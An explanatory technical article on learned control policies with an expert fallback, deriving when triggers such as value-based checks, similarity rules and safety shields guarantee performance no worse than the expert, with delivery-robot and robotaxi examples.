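# Expert fallback for learned policies, and when it guarantees performance no worse than the expert's

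## A learned policy with an expert in reserve

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation a machine may meet. Engineers now often train a policy by having a computer adjust a neural network, using recorded examples or trial and error, until the policy scores well. A learned policy can do very well on average and still fail badly in a situation that was missing from its training. One safeguard is to keep an expert in reserve and let it take over in certain situations. The expert may be a human, a controller whose behaviour engineers have verified, or a stronger policy. The combination provably does no worse than the expert alone under some conditions, though each of them can fail in practice.

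Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics together run about 100 delivery robots in Chicago. Both companies employ remote operators who monitor the robots and help control them, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). The software that drives by default is the learned policy, and the operator is the expert. An expert in this sense need not be skilled, so a guarantee of doing no worse than the expert only means doing no worse than the operator. On 24 March 2026, a Coco robot collided with a bus shelter. The company said that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter to get around a post.

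The idea has roots in two fields. In control engineering, the Simplex architecture switches from an advanced but unverified controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. In machine learning, the usual reference is "ask for help", which goes back to Clouse's 1996 thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (later papers tend to cite it as a 1997 technical report). According to García and Fernández's survey of safe reinforcement learning, Clouse had the learner ask its teacher for an action either at a fixed percentage of time steps or whenever its estimates for the best and worst available actions were nearly equal. In 1992, Clouse and Utgoff had instead let a human watch the learner and supply an action whenever the human thought it necessary.

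### States, returns and the trigger

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy improves by collecting rewards, models a task as a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward at each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, a state is its position together with everything else that matters, such as traffic, kerbs and the time left for the order. The actions are to drive on, turn or wait. The rewards might be points for a delivery, with a deduction for delay and a large deduction for a crash. In this model, both policies choose actions using the full state. Real sensors don't capture the full state, so a proof in the model does not by itself cover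 a robot that cannot see the glass.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards. If the trip lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, the sum has H terms. For tasks without a natural end, researchers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps then contribute much to the return, which is a hundred steps when γ = 0.99. J(π) is the expected return of π from the starting distribution.

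The expert value of a state, V_E(s), is the expected future return if the expert acts from there on. Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once and then letting the expert act. The difference

A_E(s, a) = Q_E(s, a) − V_E(s)

is the expert advantage of the action. Suppose the robot waits at a kerb where the operator, driving from there, would earn 8 points on average. If pulling out now and then handing over would earn 7.5, pulling out has an expert advantage of −0.5. If the robot's next move is a shortcut that the operator would have missed, worth 8.3, the advantage is +0.3. So an action can be better than the expert's own choice even when the expert does all the driving afterwards.

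One more quantity matters later: how often a policy is in each state. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use the standard discounted form of this visitation distribution,

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s),

and with a fixed horizon one simply averages Pr(s_t = s) over the H steps. The distribution belongs to the policy as much as to the street. An operator who keeps to wide pavements will almost never be in an alley, and a learned policy that likes short routes may be there every day.

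Now the combination. Write π_L for the learned policy, π_E for the expert, and T(s) for the trigger, which is 1 in states where the expert takes over and 0 elsewhere. The combined policy is

π_C(a | s) = T(s) π_E(a | s) + (1 − T(s)) π_L(a | s).

Because T(s) is either 0 or 1, exactly one of the two policies chooses the action at each step. Other designs average the two commands, as in Rosenstein and Barto's work, which García and Fernández describe. But if one policy would pass a post on the left and the other on the right, the averaged command steers into it.

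### How long the expert keeps control

The formula leaves open how long a takeover lasts, and three arrangements are common.

In the one-step arrangement, the expert acts once and the trigger decides afresh in the next state. Clouse's learner worked this way, as does the advisor in delegative reinforcement learning, a theoretical setting from Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One-step takeovers use little of the expert's time, but a single good action helps little if the learned policy undoes it a moment later. Affinita, Xu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hand over control in blocks of several steps for a related reason. The outcome of one action depends mostly on the actions that follow it, so it is hard to tell from single actions which of two policies is doing better.

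Alternatively, the expert finishes the episode, so once the trigger fires it stays at 1 until the robot arrives. The formula still applies if the state records whether a takeover has happened. This arrangement is the easiest to analyse, because the expected return from the handover state is, by definition, the expert value of that state. It also takes a lot of the operator's time, since one awkward kerb at the start of a trip means the operator must control the robot for the rest of it. A compromise is to decide when to return control to the learned policy as well as when to hand it to the expert.

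The system may also simply stop, with nobody taking over. Waymo's robotaxis did this during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to their depots in waves. In the formula, stopping is an expert whose only action is to stay put. The guarantee is then only that the system performs no worse than a parked vehicle, and how reassuring that is depends on where the vehicle parks.

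### An expert who stays and an expert who leaves

Much of the teacher-student literature concerns experts that are used only during training. In DAgger, a well-known method for learning from an expert's corrections, training runs switch at random between the expert and the learned policy, and the expert's share decays from one iteration to the next, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. Affinita and colleagues make that share a parameter that is adjusted during training. Without a penalty for using the expert, the parameter would stop falling once the learner matched the expert, because both would then earn the same reward. They therefore penalize every block in which the expert acts, so its share falls to zero and the final policy acts without it.

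Products can also come to rely less on human operators. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco's next model would operate fully autonomously rather than rely on remote drivers.

Guarantees from the training literature still matter for systems that keep their expert. Xue and colleagues study a trigger that fires when the learned policy's next action would, on average, fall short of the expert value by more than a tolerance ε. They prove that the return of the combined policy, during training, is at least

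J(π_E) − ε/(1 − γ),

with a smaller shortfall the more the expert intervenes. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the combination can lose at most one point of return. Training plays no part in this inequality. It holds for any learned policy whatever, so it holds for the one that training has reached at any given moment, including the last. If engineers freeze that policy and deploy it with the same expert, the same trigger and an unchanged environment, the inequality describes the deployed system. It does assume that the trigger uses the true expert values, and in practice it has to use estimates.

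The inequality no longer applies once the operator is removed. Xue and colleagues separately bound how far the learned policy alone can drift from the combined policy. They measure the distance between the two policies' visitation distributions by adding up the absolute differences over all states, which gives 0 if the policies visit the same states equally often and 2 if they have no state in common. This distance is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average disagreement between the expert's and the learned policy's action probabilities, counting steps without a takeover as zero. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99. If the expert, whenever it takes over, does something the learned policy would never have done, the bound exceeds 2 and is uninformative once the expert acts in more than about 1 per cent of steps. In experiments, Xue and colleagues found that learned policies driving alone in test environments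 held out from training collected more reward than the imperfect experts that taught them. This is a good result, but the inequality above does not imply it.

### Three meanings of "no worse than the expert"

The phrase can refer to expected return: J(π_C) ≥ J(π_E), perhaps with a small slack as above. It can refer to the probability of a disaster: the combined policy enters some set of unacceptable states no more often than the expert would. Or it can refer to regret over a long run. Regret is the expert's expected return minus the combined policy's, over the same period and from the same start, and the usual demand is that it grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. (Kosoy, like most theorists of learning, measures regret against the best possible policy instead, which is a harder standard.)

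Suppose a careful trip by the operator earns 8 points, a fast trip earns 10, and a crash loses 100. Suppose also that the operator crashes once in 10,000 trips.

| | Expected return per trip | Chance of a crash per trip | Regret over 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 7.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Fast combination | 9.90 | 1 in 1,000 | −19,100 |
| Robot that stays parked | 0 | 0 | 79,900 |
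| Slow starter | 2.99 for 100 trips, then 7.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 |

The fast combination has higher return and lower regret than the operator, but it crashes ten times as often. The parked robot never crashes and earns nothing. The slow starter loses five points a trip while it learns during its first hundred trips, then matches the operator, so its regret stays at 500 however long it runs. Customers who ordered in the first week still got much worse service than the operator would have given them. A system that loses 0.1 points on every trip does almost as well as the operator on any one of them, but its regret grows without limit.

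Xue and colleagues subtract a weighted safety cost from the reward, so that they need only the guarantee on return. Under the bound they get, the combined policy's safety cost is at most the expert's, plus a small term from the tolerance, plus the extra reward the combined policy earns divided by the weight on safety. The bound therefore permits more harm as that extra reward grows. In the invented example, the extra reward is 2 points and the weight is 100, which permits about one additional crash in every 50 trips, or about 200 times the operator's rate. Raising the weight to 10,000 reduces this to two additional crashes in 10,000 trips, which is still twice the operator's rate. As long as faster trips earn more reward, no finite weight brings the number of additional crashes permitted down to zero.

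Other work separates these meanings explicitly. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) bounds the difference between the mixed policy's return and the teacher's, but notes that this analysis does not establish that the safety constraints hold. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) instead give a guarantee about reaching a goal. Their wrapper combines a learned policy with a fallback controller at deployment. If the fallback alone would eventually reach a given goal region and stay there with at least a certain probability, then so does the combination, provided the value estimate used by the trigger has an upper limit. The theorem does not cover return or accidents along the way, so a delivery robot that hits something before completing its delivery still counts as having reached the goal.

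### The rate of calls

Setting T(s) = 1 everywhere trivially satisfies all three meanings. The combined policy is then identical to the expert, so it has the same return and chance of disaster, and its regret is zero. This works for any learned policy, including one that steers at random. A guarantee relative to the expert therefore cannot be used to judge the learned policy without knowing how often the expert acted.

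The natural measure is the share of time in which the trigger is 1 under the combined policy's own visitation distribution,

Σ_s d_C(s) T(s),

where d_C is the visitation distribution of π_C. Measuring it on the operator's own trips would give the wrong number, because the combined policy goes to other places. Over a long run one can instead count queries, the occasions on which the system asks the expert to act or to name an action. Kosoy's theorem bounds the number of queries as well as the regret. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, put both concerns into one score by charging for each step the expert takes, so that at the full price a system which always delegates scores about zero.

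Expert fallback may take a lot of human work even when the expert rarely steps in. When the human decides when to intervene, as in Clouse and Utgoff's system, they have to watch all the time, which García and Fernández point out may take too much time or money. Letting the machine call the operator removes the need for constant monitoring, but the system then depends on the trigger to call at the right times.

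The average rate of calls to the expert can also mislead, because calls can coincide. Suppose ten robots share one operator and each needs her 5 per cent of the time. If the calls are independent, she is idle for more than half the time, but two or more robots need her at once about 9 per cent of the time. Calls are often not independent. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the San Francisco power cut. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a human for confirmation first, and the outage made many of them ask at the same time. The requests piled up, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. The theorems use the value of an expert who acts at the moment of handover. A person who answers after several minutes is in effect a different and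 weaker expert, so the guarantee depends on the call rate at the busiest hour.

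## Why the combined policy can match the expert

Calling the expert in every difficult state does not guarantee results as good as the expert's. For example, a delivery robot might come to a fork on an ordinary stretch of pavement. The operator would take the road, which earns 0.9 on average. But nobody has marked the fork as hard, so the learned policy stays in control and takes a shortcut that ends at a ledge. The trigger fires at the ledge, and the operator gets the robot down as best she can, which earns 0.4. The combined policy earns 0.5 less than the operator would alone, even though she acted in every state marked hard.

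The robot lost the whole 0.5 at the fork, before the operator touched the controls. Anyone who reads the trip records is likely to blame the operator, because they show the robot driving for weeks without incident while her takeovers end badly. A manager might decide that she needs more training. Finding who is responsible on any trip requires a way to attribute each loss to the step that caused it.

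### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance difference lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The lemma gives the difference in expected return between any two policies, in this case the combined policy and the expert.

Taking an action earns a reward r and leads to a next state s′, where the expert takes over. The expert advantage of the action is therefore

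A_E(s, a) = E[r + γV_E(s′)] − V_E(s),

where E[·] averages over the possible rewards and next states. Now let the combined policy drive a whole trip, and add up the advantages of its actions with weight γ^t on step t. Leaving out the averages, the sum begins

[r_0 + γV_E(s_1) − V_E(s_0)] + [γr_1 + γ²V_E(s_2) − γV_E(s_1)] + [γ²r_2 + γ³V_E(s_3) − γ²V_E(s_2)] + …

The term γV_E(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does every later expert value. Only the discounted rewards and −V_E(s_0) remain. Averaged over trips, the rewards come to J(π_C), and V_E(s_0) comes to J(π_E). Hence

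J(π_C) − J(π_E) = E_C[Σ_t γ^t A_E(s_t, a_t)],

where E_C averages over trips of the combined policy. For trips of a fixed length H, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, give the same result without discounting.

The next step is to separate the moments when the expert acts from the rest. The average of Q_E(s, a) over the expert's own choices is V_E(s), by definition, so the expert's own actions have an average advantage of zero and its steps drop out of the sum. What is left is

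J(π_C) − J(π_E) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_C(s) (1 − T(s)) A_E(s, π_L),

where A_E(s, π_L) is the average expert advantage of the actions that the learned policy would take in state s. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), while d_C adds up to 1.

This equality holds regardless of how good either policy is. If the learned policy's actions have an expert advantage of zero or more wherever it acts, the combined policy does at least as well as the expert. If the advantage is sometimes negative, the formula gives the exact loss.

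The expert's steps contribute zero to the gap because, on average, she earns what the state was worth when she took over. At the ledge, for example, the state is worth 0.4 and she earns 0.4. At the fork, the shortcut takes the robot from a state worth 0.9 to one worth 0.4, so that step contributes −0.5.

The weights d_C(s) come from the combined policy's own trips, as they did for the rate of calls. Engineers who test the learned policy on routes recorded from the operator are therefore averaging with the wrong weights. Kakade and Langford point out that advantages can be small on average over the states one policy visits and large over the states another visits.

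### A trigger that checks the expert advantage

The formula leads directly to the trigger of Xue and colleagues, which is value-based: it compares expected returns. In symbols, it fires when

V_E(s) − Σ_a π_L(a | s) Q_E(s, a) > ε.

The left-hand side equals −A_E(s, π_L). At the fork it is 0.5, which exceeds the tolerance ε = 0.01, so the trigger fires, the operator takes the road, and the combined policy earns 0.9.

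The guarantee now takes one line. Wherever the learned policy is still in charge, A_E(s, π_L) is at least −ε. Let λ = Σ_s d_C(s)(1 − T(s)) be its share of discounted time. Then

J(π_C) ≥ J(π_E) − λε/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. With ε = 0.01, a share of 0.8 lowers the possible loss from the one point given earlier to 0.8. With ε = 0, the combined policy loses nothing. The inequality does not limit how much the combined policy can gain.

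The theorem published by Xue and colleagues has 1 − β in place of λ. Here β is the rate of intervention weighted by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, not the expert's share of time. A step therefore counts heavily if the policies would choose opposite actions and hardly at all if they nearly agree. With this β, the bound can fail. Suppose a robot meets roundabouts and crossroads at random, equally often, and earns 1 point for each correct turn and 0 for each wrong one. The operator always turns correctly. The learned policy is always wrong at roundabouts, so the trigger fires there. At crossroads it is wrong once in a hundred times, so it loses 0.01 points on average, which is exactly the tolerance, and the trigger does not fire. The combined policy therefore loses an average of 0.01 points on half its steps, or 0.5 points in all at γ = 0.99. But almost all the disagreement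 is at roundabouts, so β is about 0.99 and the published bound on the total loss is only about 0.01.

The version with λ allows 0.5, which is exactly right in this case. The paper's proof factors 1 − β out of a sum, which is valid only for a different definition of β. The appendix restates the theorem without this factor, giving the bound ε/(1 − γ), which is correct because λ can't exceed 1.

The guarantee is weaker when the tolerance ε is larger, and in practice ε can be large. Most of the experiments by Xue and colleagues use MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99. The bound then allows a loss of 120 points, six times the 20-point bonus for reaching the destination. They chose their thresholds to keep the expert in charge for less than 5 per cent of steps, and found that changing ε made little difference to performance. The bound probably explains little of their good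 driving results.

### Checking each action, and counting crashes

Xue and colleagues' trigger averages over the actions the learned policy might take in a state. A trigger can instead check each action the policy proposes. Suppose the robot's usual move at some corner gains 0.02 relative to the operator, but one time in ten it does something that loses 0.1. The average is +0.008, so the first trigger doesn't intervene even with ε = 0. Checking each proposal would allow the usual move and replace the bad one with the operator's choice, raising the average to +0.018. The lemma still applies because the replacement is the expert's own action, which contributes zero on average.

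Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, check proposals in this way, but they measure danger instead of return. Their expert is a backup policy, and their trigger fires when a proposed action would raise the probability of a crash, with the backup driving afterwards, by more than a threshold η. The same cancellation then gives

P_C(crash) ≤ P_E(crash) + η/(1 − γ),

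where the probabilities give less weight to crashes further in the future.

A system can check both the loss of return and the added danger, and hand over to the expert when either check fails. The learned policy then acts only where both are small, and the expert's steps add zero to both sums, so both guarantees hold at once. With separate checks, faster trips can't make up for additional crashes, as they can when a crash penalty is added to the reward. The system calls the expert more often than it would with only one check.

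Wagener and colleagues require the backup to be safe only when it takes over in the states where trips start. It may be unable to prevent a crash from halfway down a flight of stairs. With η = 0, the trigger blocks any action that would raise the probability of a crash above what it would be if the backup took over at once, so the total probability never exceeds the backup's own from the start. If the robot is already on the stairs, where the backup would crash anyway, no proposed action can be worse than the backup's, so the trigger does not fire. A trigger that fired whenever danger was high would keep handing control to a backup that could not prevent the crash.

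At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing at most one additional crash per thousand trips, with crashes discounted as above, requires η to be no more than 0.00001. Wagener and colleagues also show that errors of up to δ in the estimated crash probabilities have the same effect as adding (1 + γ)δ to the threshold. Even with η = 0, the estimates would have to be right to within about five in a million for every state and action to meet this guarantee. In their simulated robot tasks, the method had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard alternatives, but that is far from demonstrating estimates this precise.

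### Triggers that compare actions

An alternative is to hand control to the expert when the learned policy would act differently from the expert, which requires no estimate of future return. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, execute the learner's action only if the expert would have chosen it with at least some minimum probability. Xue and colleagues analyse a similar rule, in which the expert takes over when the learned policy gives too little probability to the actions the expert tends to take.

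What does similarity guarantee? Let p(s) be the share of probability on which the two policies disagree in state s, which is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. With rewards between 0 and 1, Q_E lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A disagreement of p can therefore change the expert value by at most p/(1 − γ), and putting this into the lemma gives

|J(π_C) − J(π_E)| ≤ p̄/(1 − γ)²,

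where p̄ is the average of p(s) over the combined policy's time, counting the expert's steps as zero. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) counts the steps on which the policies may differ, and the other is what a single different action can cost in everything that follows. Xue and colleagues' theorem has the same square, with the disagreement expressed through the trigger's threshold and the randomness of the expert's choices.

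At γ = 0.99, the multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound then guarantees a loss of at most 0.8 points only if the policies disagree on no more than 8 steps in 100,000. If they disagree on 1 per cent of steps, the bound is useless because it reaches 100, the whole return.

This can actually happen and is not just the result of a loose calculation. Suppose a robot follows a path along the top of a wall for 100 steps and earns 1 point per step. The expert operator never slips. The learned policy has a 1 per cent chance of stepping off the edge at each step, after which the robot earns nothing more. The two policies agree 99 per cent of the time, so a similarity trigger may well not fire, and the robot's expected return falls from 100 to about 63. A value-based trigger would fire immediately, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 99 points is an expected loss of 0.99 points.

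The bound also limits how much a combined policy that must stay close to the expert can outperform it. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle, which the cautious expert follows. Whenever the learned policy starts to overtake, a similarity trigger hands control to the expert, so the car never gets past. A value-based trigger allows overtaking if the expected return is high enough.

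Xue and colleagues' experiments fit this account fairly well. They trained learners in MetaDrive with experts of high, medium and low quality. The medium and low experts clearly held back learners trained with Peng and colleagues' similarity trigger. Learners trained with the value-based trigger settled within 200,000 steps at a return that did not depend on the expert's quality. The value-based trigger's intervention rate also dropped quickly, while the similarity trigger's rate stayed high. The returns are for trained learners driving alone, so they are only indirect evidence about the combined policy.

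On a pendulum task, however, the similarity trigger did best of all the methods. The pendulum has only one control, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the expert's action was already close to the best one, so staying near it did little harm. The similarity trigger also depends on how random the expert is. When the expert varied its actions less, more of the learner's proposals looked unlikely, so the expert intervened more often, and the learner performed very poorly.

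Peng and colleagues' own guarantee concerns accidents, and it asks much more of the expert than Wagener and colleagues do. They assume that in every state, the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most some small q. If the minimum probability for letting an action through is m, they bound the expected discounted number of failures by

q/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/m + γK/(1 − γ)),

where K measures the largest set of actions that can pass the check in any one state. The term 1/m has a simple explanation. An expert who fails at most once in a million steps, and who takes a certain action a tenth of the time, can't be taking an action that fails more than ten times in a million.

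Suppose q is one in a million, γ = 0.99, m = 0.1, and at most two actions ever pass. The bound is then 0.0001 for the expert alone and about 0.02 for the combined policy, some 200 times higher. Raising m lowers the combined policy's bound, but fewer of the learner's actions then pass.

Peng and colleagues also describe how training can fail even when the combined policy's return looks good. If the learner always proposes dangerous actions, the expert does all the driving. By the lemma, every step then contributes zero and the combined policy earns exactly the expert's return, but the learner still can't drive. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues limit the number of interventions per episode, while Xue and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward just before each takeover.

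### When the values are only estimates

Everything said so far about value-based triggers assumes that the trigger has the true Q_E. A real trigger has an estimate, usually from a neural network. Suppose that every estimate is within δ of the truth. The trigger compares two of them, the value of the expert's choice and the value of the learned policy's. If one is too low and the other too high, it underestimates the loss by 2δ. An action that costs as much as ε + 2δ can then get through, and the guarantee becomes

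J(π_C) ≥ J(π_E) − λ(ε + 2δ)/(1 − γ).

In the earlier example, an error of 0.02 raises the possible loss from 0.8 points to 4 (0.8 × 0.05 × 100). Most of this comes from the estimates, since setting ε to zero would only reduce it to 3.2. Kakade and Langford quote an older result of the same form, in which a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can fall short of the original policy by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 3.96 here.

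An error of 0.02 is only one part in 5,000 when values can reach 100. If the estimates were off by 1 per cent of the maximum return, the bound would allow a loss of more than 100 points and so would guarantee nothing. This is the worst case, in which the estimates err in the harmful direction in every state the combined policy visits. Random errors would do less damage. But a learned policy that trains with the trigger in place may drift towards actions whose estimated values are too high, because those are the bad actions that the trigger lets through.

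Estimation errors matter only if they change the trigger's decision. At the fork, the true loss is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.01, so both estimates would have to be wrong by about 0.245, in opposite directions, to hide the loss. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a similar margin for an agent that defers to a mentor when the value it expects is low. If returns lie between −L and 1 and the agent's predicted probabilities are off by at most b, its values are off by at most (L + 1)b. With a penalty of 100 for a crash, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities can shift a value by about 0.1. Severe penalties therefore make the trigger more sensitive to small prediction errors.

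A single error limit for every state and action is a very strong assumption, but recent work still relies on it. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner decides when a language model's advice is worth its cost, and the proofs assume error limits that hold for all action values at once. Malaniya and colleagues guarantee only that the system reaches its goal, so they don't need the estimates to match the true values.

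Xue and colleagues deal with the problem in practice by training ten value networks from different starting weights. The expert also takes over when the networks' estimates for the learned policy's action differ too much. They found that using several networks mattered for performance, but the exact limit on this difference did not. Networks trained on the same data can still give similar but wrong estimates, especially in states missing from the data.

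### Following whichever policy has the higher value

A different rule compares the expected returns of running each policy alone to the end. Let V_L(s) be this return for the learned policy from state s, and V_E(s) the same for the expert. In each state, the rule follows the learned policy if V_L(s) is higher than V_E(s), and the expert otherwise. Cheng and colleagues prove that this rule does no worse than either policy alone, from any state.

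The proof reuses the cancellation from the lemma, with M(s) = max(V_L(s), V_E(s)) in place of the expert value. Suppose that V_L(s) is the higher of the two, so that the learned policy acts. On average,

r + γM(s′) ≥ r + γV_L(s′) = V_L(s) = M(s).

The first equality follows from the definition of V_L as the learned policy's value, and the inequality holds because M is never below V_L. If the expert acts, the same line holds with V_E. So at every step, the reward plus the discounted M of the next state is on average at least the M of the current state. When we add up the steps as before, the later values cancel, and the combination's return from the start is at least M(s_0), which is at least as high as both V_L(s_0) and V_E(s_0).

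The gain can be large. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one policy always goes left on a branching path and the other always goes right. Each earns 1/2 on its own, but switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns 1, the best possible result. If the expert has the higher value in every state, however, this rule always hands over to the expert.

Neither the higher-value rule nor the check on expert advantage is better in all cases. Suppose the fork leads to a narrow bridge that the learned policy can cross by itself, earning 0.95, while the operator would earn only 0.4 if she took over on the bridge. The advantage check blocks the bridge because it evaluates the first step as if she drives afterwards. The higher-value rule allows it and earns 0.95. Now suppose instead that the learned policy makes a good first turn, worth 0.95 if the operator drives the rest, but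 crashes soon afterwards if left alone. Its own value is then close to zero, so the higher-value rule gives the operator control from the start and earns 0.9. The advantage check lets the robot make the turn and can still earn 0.95.

Cheng and colleagues prefer to score every available action by its reward plus the M of the next state, and to take the highest-scoring one. This rule also does no worse than either policy, and it may select an action that neither policy would have taken. It handles both of these cases, though Cheng and colleagues show that it can do worse than the simpler rule in others.

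The bridge is also risky, because the robot earns 0.95 only if the learned policy stays in control all the way across. If another safety check calls the operator halfway, the robot earns 0.4, which is less than if it had never gone onto the bridge.

If errors in the values make the combination follow a policy worth up to b less than the better one at each step, the guarantee weakens by at most b per step, or Hb over a trip of H steps. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind and shows that much of the gain from combining policies can still be lost. In its example, two policies are each worth almost nothing at the start, but switching between them at the right moments earns nearly 1 point per step. A tiny error in the values at the first state makes the system follow the wrong policy and earn nothing.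 The guarantee still holds, because neither policy alone would have earned more than a tiny amount from there.

Hussing and colleagues also replace the single error limit for all states with a limit on the average error. Their algorithm builds the combination one step at a time. It runs the combination as far as step h, lets one of the policies finish the trip, and uses the results to estimate that policy's value. The estimates therefore come from states that the combination reaches, and only the average squared error over those states has to be small. But the permitted error shrinks with the fourth power of the trip length H, so doubling the length makes the limit sixteen times stricter. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the combination always did at least as well as the better of the two policies, and it sometimes completed a task that neither could complete alone.

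### Four premises

The lemma holds in any Markov decision process, but whether a learned policy with expert fallback will match the expert in practice depends on four further conditions.

1. The expert performs as assumed where it takes over. The zero for the expert's steps is correct only if the person or controller that takes over earns the value used in the calculation. If the operator earned 0.4 at ledges in daylight and earns 0.1 at night, the trigger will approve night-time shortcuts that it ought to block.

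2. Handover comes before value is lost. At the ledge the operator can't get back the 0.5 that the robot lost at the fork, and how much a late handover costs depends on how well she can recover.

3. The learned policy's remaining actions cost little. Nobody intervenes in a step that costs 0.01, but a hundred such steps cost as much as one serious mistake.

4. The trigger can tell. It has to estimate the expert advantage closely enough, before the action, from what the robot senses. A robot that can't see the glass in a bus shelter will work out the advantage of driving through an empty space.

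## Handing over while recovery is still possible

Handing over late can lose far more than the 0.5 points the robot lost at the fork. If a car is 30 metres from a wall and needs 40 metres to stop, it will hit the wall whoever is driving. A trigger that fires only once the trouble is visible can therefore hand over too late for anyone to recover.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set R contains every state from which the expert can still reach an acceptable outcome. The guarantee determines which outcomes are acceptable. If it rules out crashes, R contains the states from which the expert never crashes, however the environment behaves. Where no expert can guarantee this, engineers can instead use the states from which the expert's probability of crashing stays below some limit. R also depends on the expert. A backup controller that brakes gently has a smaller recoverable set than one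 that brakes hard.

R depends on what can still happen from a state, whereas the visitation distribution measures how often a policy is there. An operator who keeps to wide pavements may never have been in the middle of a road, yet she could easily drive the robot out of it. A learned policy may pass the top of a staircase every day, where one wrong turn would cause a fall that no operator could stop. Trip records show which states are common, but they show which are recoverable only if somebody has tried to recover from those states.

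### Checking every possible next state

The next state has to be recoverable as well as acceptable. The car 30 metres from the wall still won't have crashed a tenth of a second later, so it would pass a check for acceptability alone. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) formalise this rule in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Let F(s, a) be the set of all states that could follow action a in state s. If F(s, a) lies entirely inside R, the system carries out the learned policy's action. Otherwise the backup acts.

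The proof is by induction. The trip starts in R. If the learned policy acts, the check has already confirmed that every possible next state is in R. If the expert acts, the next state is also in R, because R consists of states from which she can avoid crashing, and she can still do so after driving for one step. So the robot stays in R at every step and never crashes, however bad the learned policy is.

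The rule counts rare transitions as much as common ones, so it blocks an action that is safe 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise sends the robot off an edge. Relaxing the rule is risky on long trips. If every action may leave R with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of leaving it at some point in 1,000 steps can reach about 10 per cent. Jin and colleagues also let the safe region change over time, so the next state must be one from which the backup works at that later time. For example, a robot halfway across a road may be able to clear it now but not after the lights change.

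The Simplex architecture applies this argument by switching between whole controllers. A shield instead checks each action and rejects or replaces any that would violate a formal safety specification. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when the fallback acts. In most systems, the learned action goes ahead if its margin exceeds a fixed minimum. The induction holds only if a margin above that minimum implies that every possible next state is in R.

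### What the model has to contain

To compute F(s, a), the system needs a model of the dynamics, but not a detailed one. Jin and colleagues use a model that lists which states can follow which, without rewards or probabilities. Including transitions that never happen makes the system more cautious than necessary, but the proof fails if the list omits one that does happen. For example, if a robot mistakes a glass wall for open space, its model omits the collision.

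A machine whose position and speed vary continuously has too many transitions to list. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) divide the dynamics into a known part and an unknown disturbance of limited size. They then compute the safe region as if an opponent chose the worst disturbance at every moment. The learned policy may do anything inside the region, and the safe control takes over only at the boundary. The limits on the disturbance are hard to choose, because wide limits shrink the region where the learned policy can act freely, and narrow ones may not cover the disturbances that actually occur. The calculation also becomes very slow as the number of variables grows.

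Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Although their model treated the aircraft as a single point mass, the quadrotor learned without crashing. They then turned on a fan, creating a disturbance the aircraft had never encountered, and the safe control alone could now let it hit the ground. A second check compared the observed disturbance with the assumed limits, detected the mismatch, and kept the quadrotor out of the region where the model had become unreliable.

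Models learned from an expert's data are also weak at predicting recoveries, because careful experts rarely need to recover from anything. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes this problem in imitation methods that use a learned model conservatively. It proposes a separate policy that explores states that matter for the task and where the model is uncertain. In simulated control tasks, where such exploration is much easier than on a street, this produced a model with better coverage of recoveries.

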